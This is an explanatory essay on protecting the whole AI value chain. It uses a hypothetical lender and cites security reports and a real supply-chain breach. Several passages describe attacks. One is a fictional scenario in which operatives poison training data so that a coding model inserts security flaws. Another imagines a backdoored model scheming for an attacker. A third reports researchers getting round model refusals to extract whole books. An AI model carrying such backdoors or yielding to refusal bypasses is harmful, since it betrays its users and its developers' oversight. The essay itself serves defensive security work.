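# Protecting the whole AI value chain: training data, pipelines and reproducibility as well as the trained model

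## The parts of an AI value chain

An AI value chain is everything that goes into making and running an AI system: data, code, settings, machines, suppliers, the trained model, and the records of how people made it. An attacker can steal or alter something at nearly every step of the long process that produces the model. An owner can also lose parts of the chain without an attack, through a failed disk or a supplier that goes out of business. Public discussion of AI security mostly concerns the trained model, since that is the part a thief can use immediately.

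The term "supply chain" overlaps with "value chain" and has two senses. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), uses it for all the steps that produce a piece of software, including in-house ones. In everyday use, it covers only what an organisation gets from outside. This narrower sense is more useful here because it separates what an organisation controls from what it has to take on trust. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as things that can come from outside.

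### A lender with two models

A hypothetical company makes personal loans and runs two models. The first estimates how likely an applicant is to default. The company trained it in-house on two million past loan applications, each matched with a record of whether the borrower repaid. It can retrain the model in an hour, but nobody can collect the loan histories again, because the applicants' circumstances have since changed and a loan's outcome isn't known until the loan ends.

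The second is a language model that the lender bought from an outside company. It reads the documents applicants send in, such as payslips and bank statements, and copies figures like monthly income into the application record. The lender doesn't have the data or code behind the model, so it could not rebuild the model if the seller withdrew it, though it could buy a different one.

The loan histories are therefore in the lender's value chain but not in its supply chain, while the language model is in both. The lender can replace the model file in an hour but can never replace the loan histories, which someone focused only on protecting the model might overlook.

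### From raw records to a working model

The lender's scoring model goes through six steps.

| Step | What it consumes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Application forms, applicants' documents, repayment records | A raw dataset |
| Cleaning | The raw dataset, cleaning code, rules for bad records | A cleaned dataset and, with luck, a list of what changed |
| Labelling | The cleaned dataset, a definition of the right answer | A labelled dataset, the labelling instructions |
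| Training | Labelled data, training code, settings, software libraries, machine time | Weights, checkpoints, logs |
| Testing | The trained model, applications held back from training | Test results, a decision to release or not |
| Deployment | The approved model, the program that serves it | A model in use, a growing log of applications and scores |

The training pipeline is the set of programs that carry out the first five steps in order. The lender's pipeline is a set of scripts that starts by pulling records of finished loans from a database and ends with a tested model.

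The choices people make when cleaning data shape the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues' examples of cleaning include removing duplicates, filling missing fields from another dataset and changing the scale of a field. Suppose the lender drops every application with no stated income. The model then learns nothing about those applicants, and a second team that kept them would get a different model from the same raw data. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the record of such changes "lineage". Their term "provenance" also covers the machines and tools involved and cryptographic proof of what went in and came out.

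Labelling attaches the right answer to each example. The lender's labels come mostly from its repayment ledger, but someone still has to decide what counts as a default. If an analyst changes the rule from 90 days late to 60, some borrowers switch from "repaid" to "defaulted" without any change in what they did. Language models also learn from raters, who score a half-trained model's answers so that further training can push the model towards the ones they liked. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a rater can change the model by deliberately rewarding wrong answers. The ratings therefore belong in the chain along with the data.

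Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how much each piece of input counts. In the simplest kind of scoring model, the estimated probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is a weight, and b is a constant that the model also learns. If the weight on "missed payments in the past year" is 0.8, each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The training program starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did, and computes a penalty called the loss. For a borrower who defaulted, the usual loss is −ln p, so a model that had put the chance of default at 10% gets a loss of 2.3, and one that had put it at 60% gets 0.5. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process. Large language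 models learn in the same way, with far more weights and a much more complex formula. The formula is the model's architecture, and the architecture and weights together make up the trained model.

The training settings include how much the program adjusts the model at each step, how many times it goes through the data, and the random seed, a number that fixes the order in which it shuffles the examples. Someone who has the data and the code but not these settings will probably get a somewhat different model.

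A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the training program saves partway through. If the lender saves one every ten minutes and the machine crashes at minute 55, it loses five minutes of work instead of the whole run. The weights alone are not enough to resume training as before, because the optimiser, the part of the program that works out each nudge, often keeps running averages of earlier nudges. The training program has to save those as well. Checkpoints hardly matter for an hour-long job, but they matter a great deal for a run that takes months on thousands of machines.

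The lender holds back some applications from training and tests the model's estimates on them. Otherwise it could not tell whether the model had learned something general or memorised its examples. The held-back applications are also worth protecting, since anyone who can alter them can make a bad model pass the test.

Before deployment, engineers save the model to a file that other machines can load. Files in some formats can run code when they are loaded, which is why Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against Python's built-in pickle format. Engineers may also shrink the model by rounding its weights to lower precision. The smaller model behaves almost identically, but it is a new file with different weights, so it needs its own record.

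The right-hand column of the table is somewhat idealised. Software developers keep their code in systems that log every change, and they can usually rebuild a program easily from a script. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe machine learning practice as looser. Datasets change through cleaning and copying without getting a new version number, and training often involves ad hoc steps that nobody writes into a central configuration. If nobody records this information at the time, most of it is lost, because the finished model has too many weights for a person to work out from them what it will do, let alone how it was made.

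### What it means to protect a part

Information security has three traditional aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read secrets, such as the incomes in the lender's loan histories. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without authority, for example by changing a loan marked "defaulted" to "repaid". Availability means that things are there when needed, so the lender can still open its ten-year-old loan records when it has to retrain its model.

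In *AI Integrity*, a policy paper about the most advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give typical threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief breaches confidentiality by copying the weights, a saboteur compromises integrity by planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger), and an attacker disrupts availability by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops working. They consider availability well protected because an outage costs a company revenue and annoys its customers. That argument is convincing for a service in daily use, but less so for an archive of old training data, whose loss has no immediate financial cost and prompts no customer complaints.

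Two tools for checking integrity come up at almost every point in the chain. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. If the lender records the hash of its two million applications on the day of training and someone later changes a single applicant's income, the recomputed hash will not match. In a separate essay, Banerjee recommends regularly checking the model weights in use against a reference hash, because an attacker with access to a company's servers could swap them for a poisoned version.

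A hash does not help if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash. A digital signature protects against this. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file has not changed since. The head of the lender's modelling team might sign each approved scoring model, and the lender's servers would then reject any model without a valid signature.

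Both tools show that a file is the one its publisher released. They do not detect changes made before publication, as NCSC New Zealand cautions about data, so a dataset poisoned before then will pass their checks.

### Why the weights came first

Early security work on advanced AI covered only part of the value chain. The most influential early study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from the American research organisation RAND, dealt only with the danger that someone would steal, copy or mimic the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

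RAND had two reasons for choosing the weights, one of which was how much a thief would gain. To build a frontier model from scratch, a rival needs data, know-how and enormous computing power. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can skip nearly all of that. The thief would still need the architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and money to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

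The other reason was that weights are more practical to protect. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is comparatively easy to notice or block, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many staff have to know it. RAND noted that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, which gives them less exclusive control over it.

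RAND explicitly excluded the confidentiality of training data, source code and architecture from its 2024 framework, along with the integrity and availability of the model. It also left data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, off its list of attacks because poisoning is an unlikely way to steal weights. An owner can therefore use the framework to assess how hard a model would be to steal, but not whether the data and pipeline behind it are intact and safe from theft, or whether the owner could run them again if necessary.

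Later work has taken up parts of this. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) found that existing security practice covers some but not all of the risks to data. For example, encryption and access controls do little against poisoned training data, which calls for filtering instead. RAND broadened its own work in 2026. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026) addressed the security of AI systems in general. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It named computing power, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to modern AI, but covered only the algorithms. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for buildings that would protect models in use against theft and tampering.

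People still quote the 2024 scale. In December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed both companies at or below level 3, which may be adequate against criminals but not against a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The rating concerns theft of weights, so a company could in principle reach level 5 and still train its next model on data that someone had poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for integrity comparable to RAND's, with a map of the threats and graded levels of defence, and offered their own paper as a start on one.

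RAND's two reasons also depend on the kind of company it had in mind, one that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run and gets much of its data from public sources. The lender's weights, by contrast, took an hour of computing to train, and its training data exists nowhere else.

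## Which parts deserve protection besides the model

The table below lists thirteen parts of the lender's chain, some of which need explaining. The software environment is the exact set of libraries and versions the code runs on. A retrieval database is a store of documents that a language model searches while it works. The lender might keep one containing the payslip layouts of large employers, so that its language model can look up where monthly income appears on the page. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give people and programs access to the other parts. Unpublished know-how is what staff have worked out but never released, such as which fields on the application form people often fill in wrongly.

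| Part | If stolen | If altered | If lost | To obtain again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Exposes two million people's finances | The model learns a false history | The lender cannot retrain | Impossible |
| Cleaned data | Same exposure | Same, with less chance that anyone notices | Short delay | Hours, from the raw data and cleaning code |
| Labels | Little harm without names attached | The model learns the wrong lesson | Delay | Weeks, from the repayment ledger |
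| Data-preparation code | Shows which records the lender drops | Whole groups of applicants vanish from training | Nobody can rebuild the cleaned data exactly | Weeks |
| Training code | No harm, since the method is standard | A faulty model | Short delay | A day |
| Settings and random seeds | No harm | A worse model | Retraining gives a slightly different model | Easy to choose afresh, impossible to recover |
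| Software environment | No harm, since the libraries are public | An attacker's code runs inside the pipeline | Old code may stop working | Days, or longer if a library has disappeared |
| Checkpoints with optimiser state | Nearly as bad as a stolen model | The fault carries over when training resumes | The run starts again | An hour |
| Test set | Someone can train a model to pass it | A bad model passes | No evidence that the model works | Depends on the kind of test |
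| Logs | Exposes recent applicants | Hides an intrusion or a wrong decision | Nobody can explain past decisions | Impossible |
| Retrieval database | Depends on the documents in it | The language model misreads payslips | The language model makes more mistakes | Weeks |
| Credentials | The thief reaches whatever they open | An intruder gains access or locks staff out | Staff cannot get in | Minutes |
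| Unpublished know-how | A rival learns it | Staff follow bad instructions | It leaves with the people who resign | Months |

A part can need one kind of protection and not another. The cleaned data needs the same secrecy as the raw data because it describes the same people, but the lender can do without a backup of it as long as the raw data and the cleaning code survive. The settings need a backup because the lender cannot retrain quite the same model without them, but they don't need secrecy because a thief has no use for them. Logs need both secrecy and backups, and the law may require the lender to keep some of them, as a later section explains.

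### Three published lists

Several organisations have published their own lists, which differ in what they leave out. The eight-country guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, has five divisions: data, machine learning models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Sherman's Atlantic Council report, *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), lists seven data components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, and the application programming interfaces and software development kits that carry data to and from a model. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has four divisions: data, model, application and infrastructure. It covers all four separately for organisations that make models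 and for those that use someone else's, and the lender does both.

Only NCSC New Zealand gives outside services their own heading. The Coalition's paper also discusses suppliers, but under the parts they supply. The separate heading is useful because it leads to advice about contracts. A customer can ask for the right to audit a supplier, limits on the supplier's use of its data in training, and a commitment to keep the service going. The lender cannot rebuild its language model, so the contract is most of the protection it has if the seller loses interest in maintaining it.

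Only Sherman lists testing data as a separate component. An organisation may save its most sensitive and realistic examples for testing, so a spy might want the test set more than the training set. Sherman leaves out computing power, human talent and AI agents (models that carry out tasks semi-independently). The list also includes datasets but not the work of producing them, so it omits data-preparation code.

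The Coalition for Secure AI describes the training pipeline in the most detail. Its paper covers the data mixture, which is the share of training examples that comes from each source, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those percentages could change what a model learns without editing any documents. The paper also covers checkpoints, since an insider could alter a recent one and then force the training run to restart from it. For models in use, it covers retrieval databases, login systems, input and output filters, and caches of earlier answers.

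None of these lists has a heading for unpublished know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover it for frontier laboratories, where it includes new training methods and ways of curating data. Some of this know-how is in code and documents, but some is only in researchers' heads, and an inventory compiled by searching servers will miss that part.

Sherman also gives a reason to distrust any policy that focuses on a single part. Around 2018, many people in Washington believed that the quantity of training data would decide which country led in AI, and some argued for weak privacy laws on that basis. When attention later moved to model weights, the privacy and security rules that had seemed like an obstacle seemed useful, because they also make weights harder to steal.

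### Why guarding the weights is not enough

Banerjee and Aarne argue that a company could keep its weights perfectly secret and still release a sabotaged model. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so anyone who can change what goes into training can change the behaviour.
2. An attacker can do this without copying the weights. Where a company collects data from public websites, the attacker need not even break in.
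3. Controls against theft look for weights going out. They do not check what goes into training, or whether the model in use is the one that the company approved.
4. Tests on the finished model will probably miss a change that shows only on a rare trigger.
5. The harm can be as serious as the harm from theft, because a great many organisations may rely on the same model.

They illustrate this with a fictional attack in 2028 in which nobody steals the model's weights. Chinese operatives break into an American AI company and study the programs that filter its training data. They then fill public code repositories with examples that will get past the filters. The company trains a coding model on these examples, and the model starts putting subtle security flaws into American software.

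The attack depends on the filtering programs, which are easy to overlook and belong under data-preparation code in the inventory. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep these programs secret, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can design data to get through it. They also want companies to protect the filters from tampering, because an attacker could swap in a less accurate filter or corrupt the data that engineers use to develop one.

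The first two premises are well supported by poisoning experiments, which a later section describes. The third follows from the purpose of theft controls, although some controls, such as strict limits on who can reach a server, help against both theft and tampering.

In a separate essay, Banerjee qualifies the fourth premise by arguing that the more systems a backdoor affects, the harder it is to hide. A backdoor that activated on all American code, as in the fictional attack, would quite possibly be discovered before release. One triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only the systems where that phrase appears.

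The fifth premise is the least certain. Banerjee and Aarne's worst case is a model that schemes for an attacker in many kinds of situations, without needing a trigger. When they wrote, they judged that models were not yet capable of this but might be in the near future. More modest harms are more plausible. The Coalition for Secure AI lists fake credit scores as one possible result of a compromised model, which would lead a lender to refuse good applicants and lend to people who cannot repay.

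If the fifth premise is too strong, protecting the inputs to training would still be worthwhile, but it might deserve less money than protecting the weights. The argument is also too narrow for the lender. It covers only integrity, but the lender has as much to fear from losing its loan histories as from someone altering them.

### The case for concentrating on the weights

A security chief could accept all five premises and still spend most of the budget on the weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, then nine months into the job, says "protecting that one file" takes "almost half of my time".

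There are good reasons to prioritise protecting the weights. RAND argued that a thief can use them almost at once, and that they are easier to guard than the training data or the architecture. A leak is also permanent, and by 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, possibly two, that had leaked. Banerjee and Aarne concede that criminals who want money have little reason to sabotage a model when theft and ransomware pay better, and that many of their proposed defences would slow down a company's work. If security staff are scarce, signing datasets would also take time they could spend protecting the weights.

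This is a strong argument for putting the weights first, but it doesn't justify protecting only the weights, because most work on the other parts helps to protect the weights too. Many of the routes to the weights that RAND listed involve stolen passwords, careless staff or vulnerable software, so a company that secures its credentials and software is also defending the weights. Intact training data can also help a company check its model. Banerjee suggests that if a company knows nobody has tampered with the data, it can run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. That would be expensive for a large model.

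Some protection costs very little. An organisation may already have access controls, encryption and monitoring for other reasons, and Sherman recommends extending them to AI data. Backups can also be cheap. If each of the lender's two million applications takes up five kilobytes, they total 10 gigabytes, and an encrypted copy would fit on a memory stick kept in a safe.

A company can also protect different parts to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their security levels for know-how on top of RAND's levels for weights, so a company has to reach a suitable level for its weights before it adds protections for know-how. Their example is a company that aims for level 4 for weights but only level 2 for know-how.

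Over a longer period, know-how may matter more than any one set of weights. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the price of computing stayed the same, a rival could match a $100 million model for about $17 million after one year and less than $3 million after two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a slower rate for language models between 2012 and 2023, about threefold a year, which would put the cost at $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. On either estimate, stolen weights lose much of their value quickly, whereas a stolen training method can improve several generations of models. But a method is useful only to someone with the data, computing power and engineers to apply it, and using stolen weights requires far less.

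For a frontier laboratory, then, the weights still come first. For the lender, which can retrain in an hour, they do not.

### Scoring the parts

Multiplying harm by difficulty of replacement gives a simple score that can help rank the other parts. Harm runs from 0 to 5, where 0 is none, 1 is a nuisance, 3 is months of trouble for the organisation, and 5 could close it or hurt people on a very large scale. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5, where 1 means the owner can replace the part within a day, 2 within a month, 3 within a year, 4 in more than a year, and 5 means it can never be replaced.

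After a theft, the owner still has the file but has lost its secrecy, so the score should reflect how hard it would be to restore that secrecy rather than to replace the file. The lender can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but it cannot make two million people's incomes private again. The lender should also score every part as if no backup existed. Otherwise the parts it already backs up would look unimportant, and someone might decide to stop backing them up.

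The owner scores theft, alteration and loss separately and keeps the highest score. The table applies this method to the lender and a frontier laboratory. It counts secrets written into code as know-how. It leaves out retrieval databases because their score depends entirely on the documents they hold.

| Part | Lender | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 5 × 5 = 25 (stolen or lost) | 4 × 3 = 12 (altered) |
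| Logs of use | 4 × 5 = 20 (stolen) | 4 × 5 = 20 (stolen) |
| Trained model and late checkpoints | 2 × 5 = 10 (stolen) | 5 × 5 = 25 (stolen) |
| Labels and raters' judgements | 4 × 2 = 8 (altered) | 5 × 3 = 15 (altered) |
| Data-preparation code | 4 × 2 = 8 (altered) | 5 × 3 = 15 (altered) |
| Unpublished know-how | 2 × 3 = 6 (lost) | 4 × 5 = 20 (stolen) |
| Training code, settings and software | 4 × 1 = 4 (altered) | 5 × 3 = 15 (altered) |

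Raw data is the lender's highest priority because it could never collect its loan histories again. It is the laboratory's lowest, since the laboratory could gather most of its web data a second time. Know-how matters more to the laboratory, whose methods may be years ahead of what a thief could work out alone. The lender uses textbook methods, so it mainly risks losing an experienced analyst. Logs are a high priority for both because they hold personal information (loan applications for the lender, users' conversations for the laboratory), and a leak can't be undone.

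The laboratory's code and labels both score 15 because correcting either is nearly as expensive as correcting the model itself. If the laboratory discovers after a training run that someone altered any of the inputs, it has to repeat the run, which can take months and cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The lender only has to correct the input and retrain for an hour. The laboratory's raw data scores slightly lower because an attacker who plants material on public websites cannot control whether it gets through the filters.

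Private training examples and raters' judgements are more exposed than a reader would expect from their place in the table, because laboratories buy some of this material from outside suppliers. One supplier, Mercor, suffered a breach, which the next section covers.

These scores are rough judgements, and a 20 is not twice as bad as a 10. Changing one of the lender's figures by a point could reorder the middle of its column, but the loan histories would still come first or tie with the logs. The scores also leave out how likely each event is. A laboratory has to expect state-backed thieves. A small lender is more likely to lose data because an employee deletes the wrong folder, so it should probably sort out its backups before it works on defences against spies.

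The formula scores credentials too low. They take minutes to replace, so even with a harm of 5 they would score only 5, and the lender would put them near the bottom of its list. But an intruder with the right key may copy everything it opens before anyone cancels it. A better rule is to give each credential the score of the most valuable part it opens, so that the key to the loan archive scores 25.

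### The held-out test set

The test set, which the table leaves out, is another awkward case. It is the lender's main evidence that the model works, although it does not affect any applicant directly and the lender can draw another sample from its archive in minutes. NCSC New Zealand warns that a comparison against reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned or otherwise compromised that data.

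Changing a small share of the test labels can hide a model's failures. Suppose a lender tests its model on 100,000 past applications, 8,000 of which ended in default, and the model rates 3,000 of those defaulters as safe. It has missed 37.5% of the defaults, so the lender would not release it. If someone then changes the labels of those 3,000 applications from "defaulted" to "repaid", they alter only 3% of the records, but the model now appears to catch all 5,000 remaining defaults.

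A leak also makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory has a test of 1,000 questions, and its model can solve 60% of new questions of that kind. If 200 of the test questions have leaked into the training data and the model has memorised the answers, it will get those 200 right and about 480 of the other 800, for a score of about 68%. The test file has not changed, so an integrity check that compares hashes will not detect the leak.

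Leaks of this sort happen easily with public tests. Sherman notes that developers could also train on datasets used for testing, such as MMMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects, and ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images. Private tests can leak when someone uses them. In one of Sherman's hypothetical cases, a government agency runs its own test set on a company's model over a poorly encrypted connection, and a foreign intelligence service intercepts the data.

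The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone could use fraudulent test results to get a malicious model approved, particularly if nobody can repeat the test. Such an attacker may not need to touch the test set. The Coalition recommends tamper-proof records of how each test worked and what it found.

The harm score for the test set is the harm of releasing a bad model that the test failed to catch, which is 4 for the lender and 5 for the laboratory. After a leak, the surviving copy is no use, so the owner has to replace it with examples that the model has never seen. The lender can hold back a different random sample and retrain on the rest in an hour, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. If it prefers to test on its most recent loans, to check that the model still works in current conditions, it has to wait for newer loans to end. That could take years, which raises the score to 4 × 4 = 16. The laboratory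 cannot retrain just to free up old examples, so it has to pay experts to write and check new questions. This may take months, which gives a score of 5 × 3 = 15.

Results from a new test set are not directly comparable with the old ones, and the owner can no longer trust the approval of any model that passed the old test after it was leaked or altered. The owner has to test those models again, which it can do only if it kept them. The lender could avoid some of this work by sealing a second sample of recent loans now, keeping it out of training, and opening it only if it has reason to doubt the first test set.

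## Theft of training data and training methods

Mercor, an American company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write training examples and grade models' answers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it can hold material from several competing laboratories at once. In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through a piece of free software the company used, and had access for most of a week.

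### From a security scanner to a data supplier

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The attack on LiteLLM began when a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers then ran the altered copy of Trivy as part of their release process.

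In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed three weaknesses in that process. Every step ran in one shared environment, that environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, and nobody had pinned Trivy to a specific version. The altered scanner could therefore read the passwords.

On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded the first of two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious versions searched each computer they ran on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

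Reports differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put it at about 40 minutes, a figure some news outlets repeated. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and is the better source because PyPI's own staff handled the reports and blocked the package. It puts the first complaint at about 11:58 and the block at about 13:11. If LiteLLM's figure were right, the malicious versions would have disappeared at 11:19, before anyone had complained. A company that checked its logs for only the first 40 minutes would miss most of the exposure.

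The malicious versions of LiteLLM received more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. PyPI's staff compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and inferred that 40 to 50% of installations take whatever version is newest. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but the summary is AI-generated, and that figure is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads unless many pipelines shared a copy.

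### What the intruder took from Mercor

PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours, but according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data.

Mercor confirmed the incident at the start of April and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. By then, Lapsus$, an extortion gang, had claimed to hold Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a claim of "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The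 samples suggest that the gang had some of Mercor's data but don't establish how much, and Mercor has not publicly stated an amount.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

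Mercor announced the results of its investigation on 25 June. Mercor (2026) wrote that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It found no loss of employee data and called the impact on customer information "very limited", because many customers have the experts work on their own platforms. One of at least seven class actions alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That would be 0.8% of five million, so both claims could be true.

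It is less clear what happened to the laboratories' secrets, because Mercor told each customer privately what it had found about that customer and has not said publicly whether the intruder took any instructions or grading criteria. Accounts of the commercial damage conflict. Mercor wrote that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it since the breach, but teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor altogether. Both can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

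### Why training methods are worth stealing

A laboratory that buys training data has to tell the supplier what it wants, and those instructions reveal part of its method. For example, a laboratory that wants its model to get better at checking loan contracts might ask lawyers to write contracts that each contain one hidden unlawful term. It might then tell graders to give five points for finding that term and take off two for each lawful term the model wrongly flags.

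A rival who stole the task instructions would learn which skill the laboratory was teaching and what kind of exercise it used. The grading criteria would be more immediately useful, because the rival could write its own contracts, have an existing model grade thousands of answers against a page of stolen criteria, and train a new model to earn high grades, all without a lawyer reading the answers.

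Data mixtures are valuable because they are expensive to find and easy to copy. If a laboratory has five sources of data and considers only multiples of 10% for each, there are 1,001 possible mixtures. At a hypothetical $1,000 per small test run, trying them all would cost about $1 million. Laboratories search more efficiently, but a thief who copies the five percentages avoids the search entirely.

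Theft of a method is also hard to prove. An investigator might recognise stolen weights because they are a particular file, but a rival that starts using a better data mixture could have found it independently. Because competing laboratories use the same suppliers, a break-in at one supplier can expose several laboratories.

Such a thief gains only limited value. The best mixture for one laboratory's data may not suit another's, and grading criteria lose their value once models reliably meet them. A supplier also has to show its instructions to the people doing the work, so some of them were never very secret. The laboratory's reasons for choosing those tasks and its record of what failed are probably worth more, and it doesn't need to share them with a supplier.

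### Recovering training data from a finished model

A trained model can reveal some of its training data, so a thief may be able to learn about the data without breaking into the owner's storage. Researchers distinguish three kinds of attack.

**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because models tend to do slightly better on examples they were trained on. Suppose an attacker has a copy of one borrower's application and knows that the borrower repaid. The lender's model gives a 90% chance of repayment, a loss of 0.11, while similar models trained without that record give 80%, a loss of 0.22. The lower loss suggests that the record was in the training data, and therefore that this person once borrowed from the lender.

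**Model inversion** means working backwards from a model's outputs to facts about its inputs. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, given only a person's name and access to the model. For the lender's scoring formula, the attack can be simple algebra. Suppose an attacker has the weights and knows that an applicant's estimated chance of default was 20%. Then z = ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4. If the constant and the known facts about the applicant add up to −3.0, and the weight on missed payments is 0.8, then

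−1.4 = −3.0 + 0.8x, so x = 2

and the attacker has learned that the applicant missed two payments. This works just as well on people who were not in the training data, so the lender needs to guard its log of scores as well as its loan histories.

**Data extraction** means getting a model to output its training examples word for word. The lender's scoring model can hardly output any of them. If it has 50 weights of four bytes each, it takes up 200 bytes, which cannot hold 10 gigabytes of applications. Large language models have billions of weights and memorise some of their training text.

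Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They tested four commercial models through the same interfaces that paying customers use. They first gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, rewording the request many times if the model refused. If the continuation matched the book, they kept asking for more. They then calculated the share of the book that came out in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

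| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to get round a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

The table shows that safeguards on a commercial model may not stop someone from extracting a long text. It doesn't reliably show which company's models leak most, because the researchers used different settings for each model and newer models have replaced all four.

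However, a famous novel is close to a worst case. Copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, and models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they see once. Text extracted from a novel can also be checked against the book, whereas a thief looking for an unknown payslip could not easily tell a real one from one the model made up.

Evidence on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given passage, is more reassuring. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on many language models they had trained on different samples of web text. The models had up to a billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. In realistic settings, the attack ranked a passage from the training data above one from outside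 it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A break-in at the archive is therefore a much greater danger to the lender than an attack through the scoring model. That would change if the lender let its language model vendor train on applicants' payslips, because a later version of that model could reproduce some of them for the vendor's other customers.

### What each protection prevents and costs

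**Encryption** scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the lender if a thief steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. It does not stop a thief who holds valid credentials, because the storage system decrypts files for anyone who appears to have permission. The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected such credentials. Encryption takes little computing time, but if the lender loses the only key to its loan histories, it permanently loses access to them, so it should keep a second copy of the key somewhere separate.

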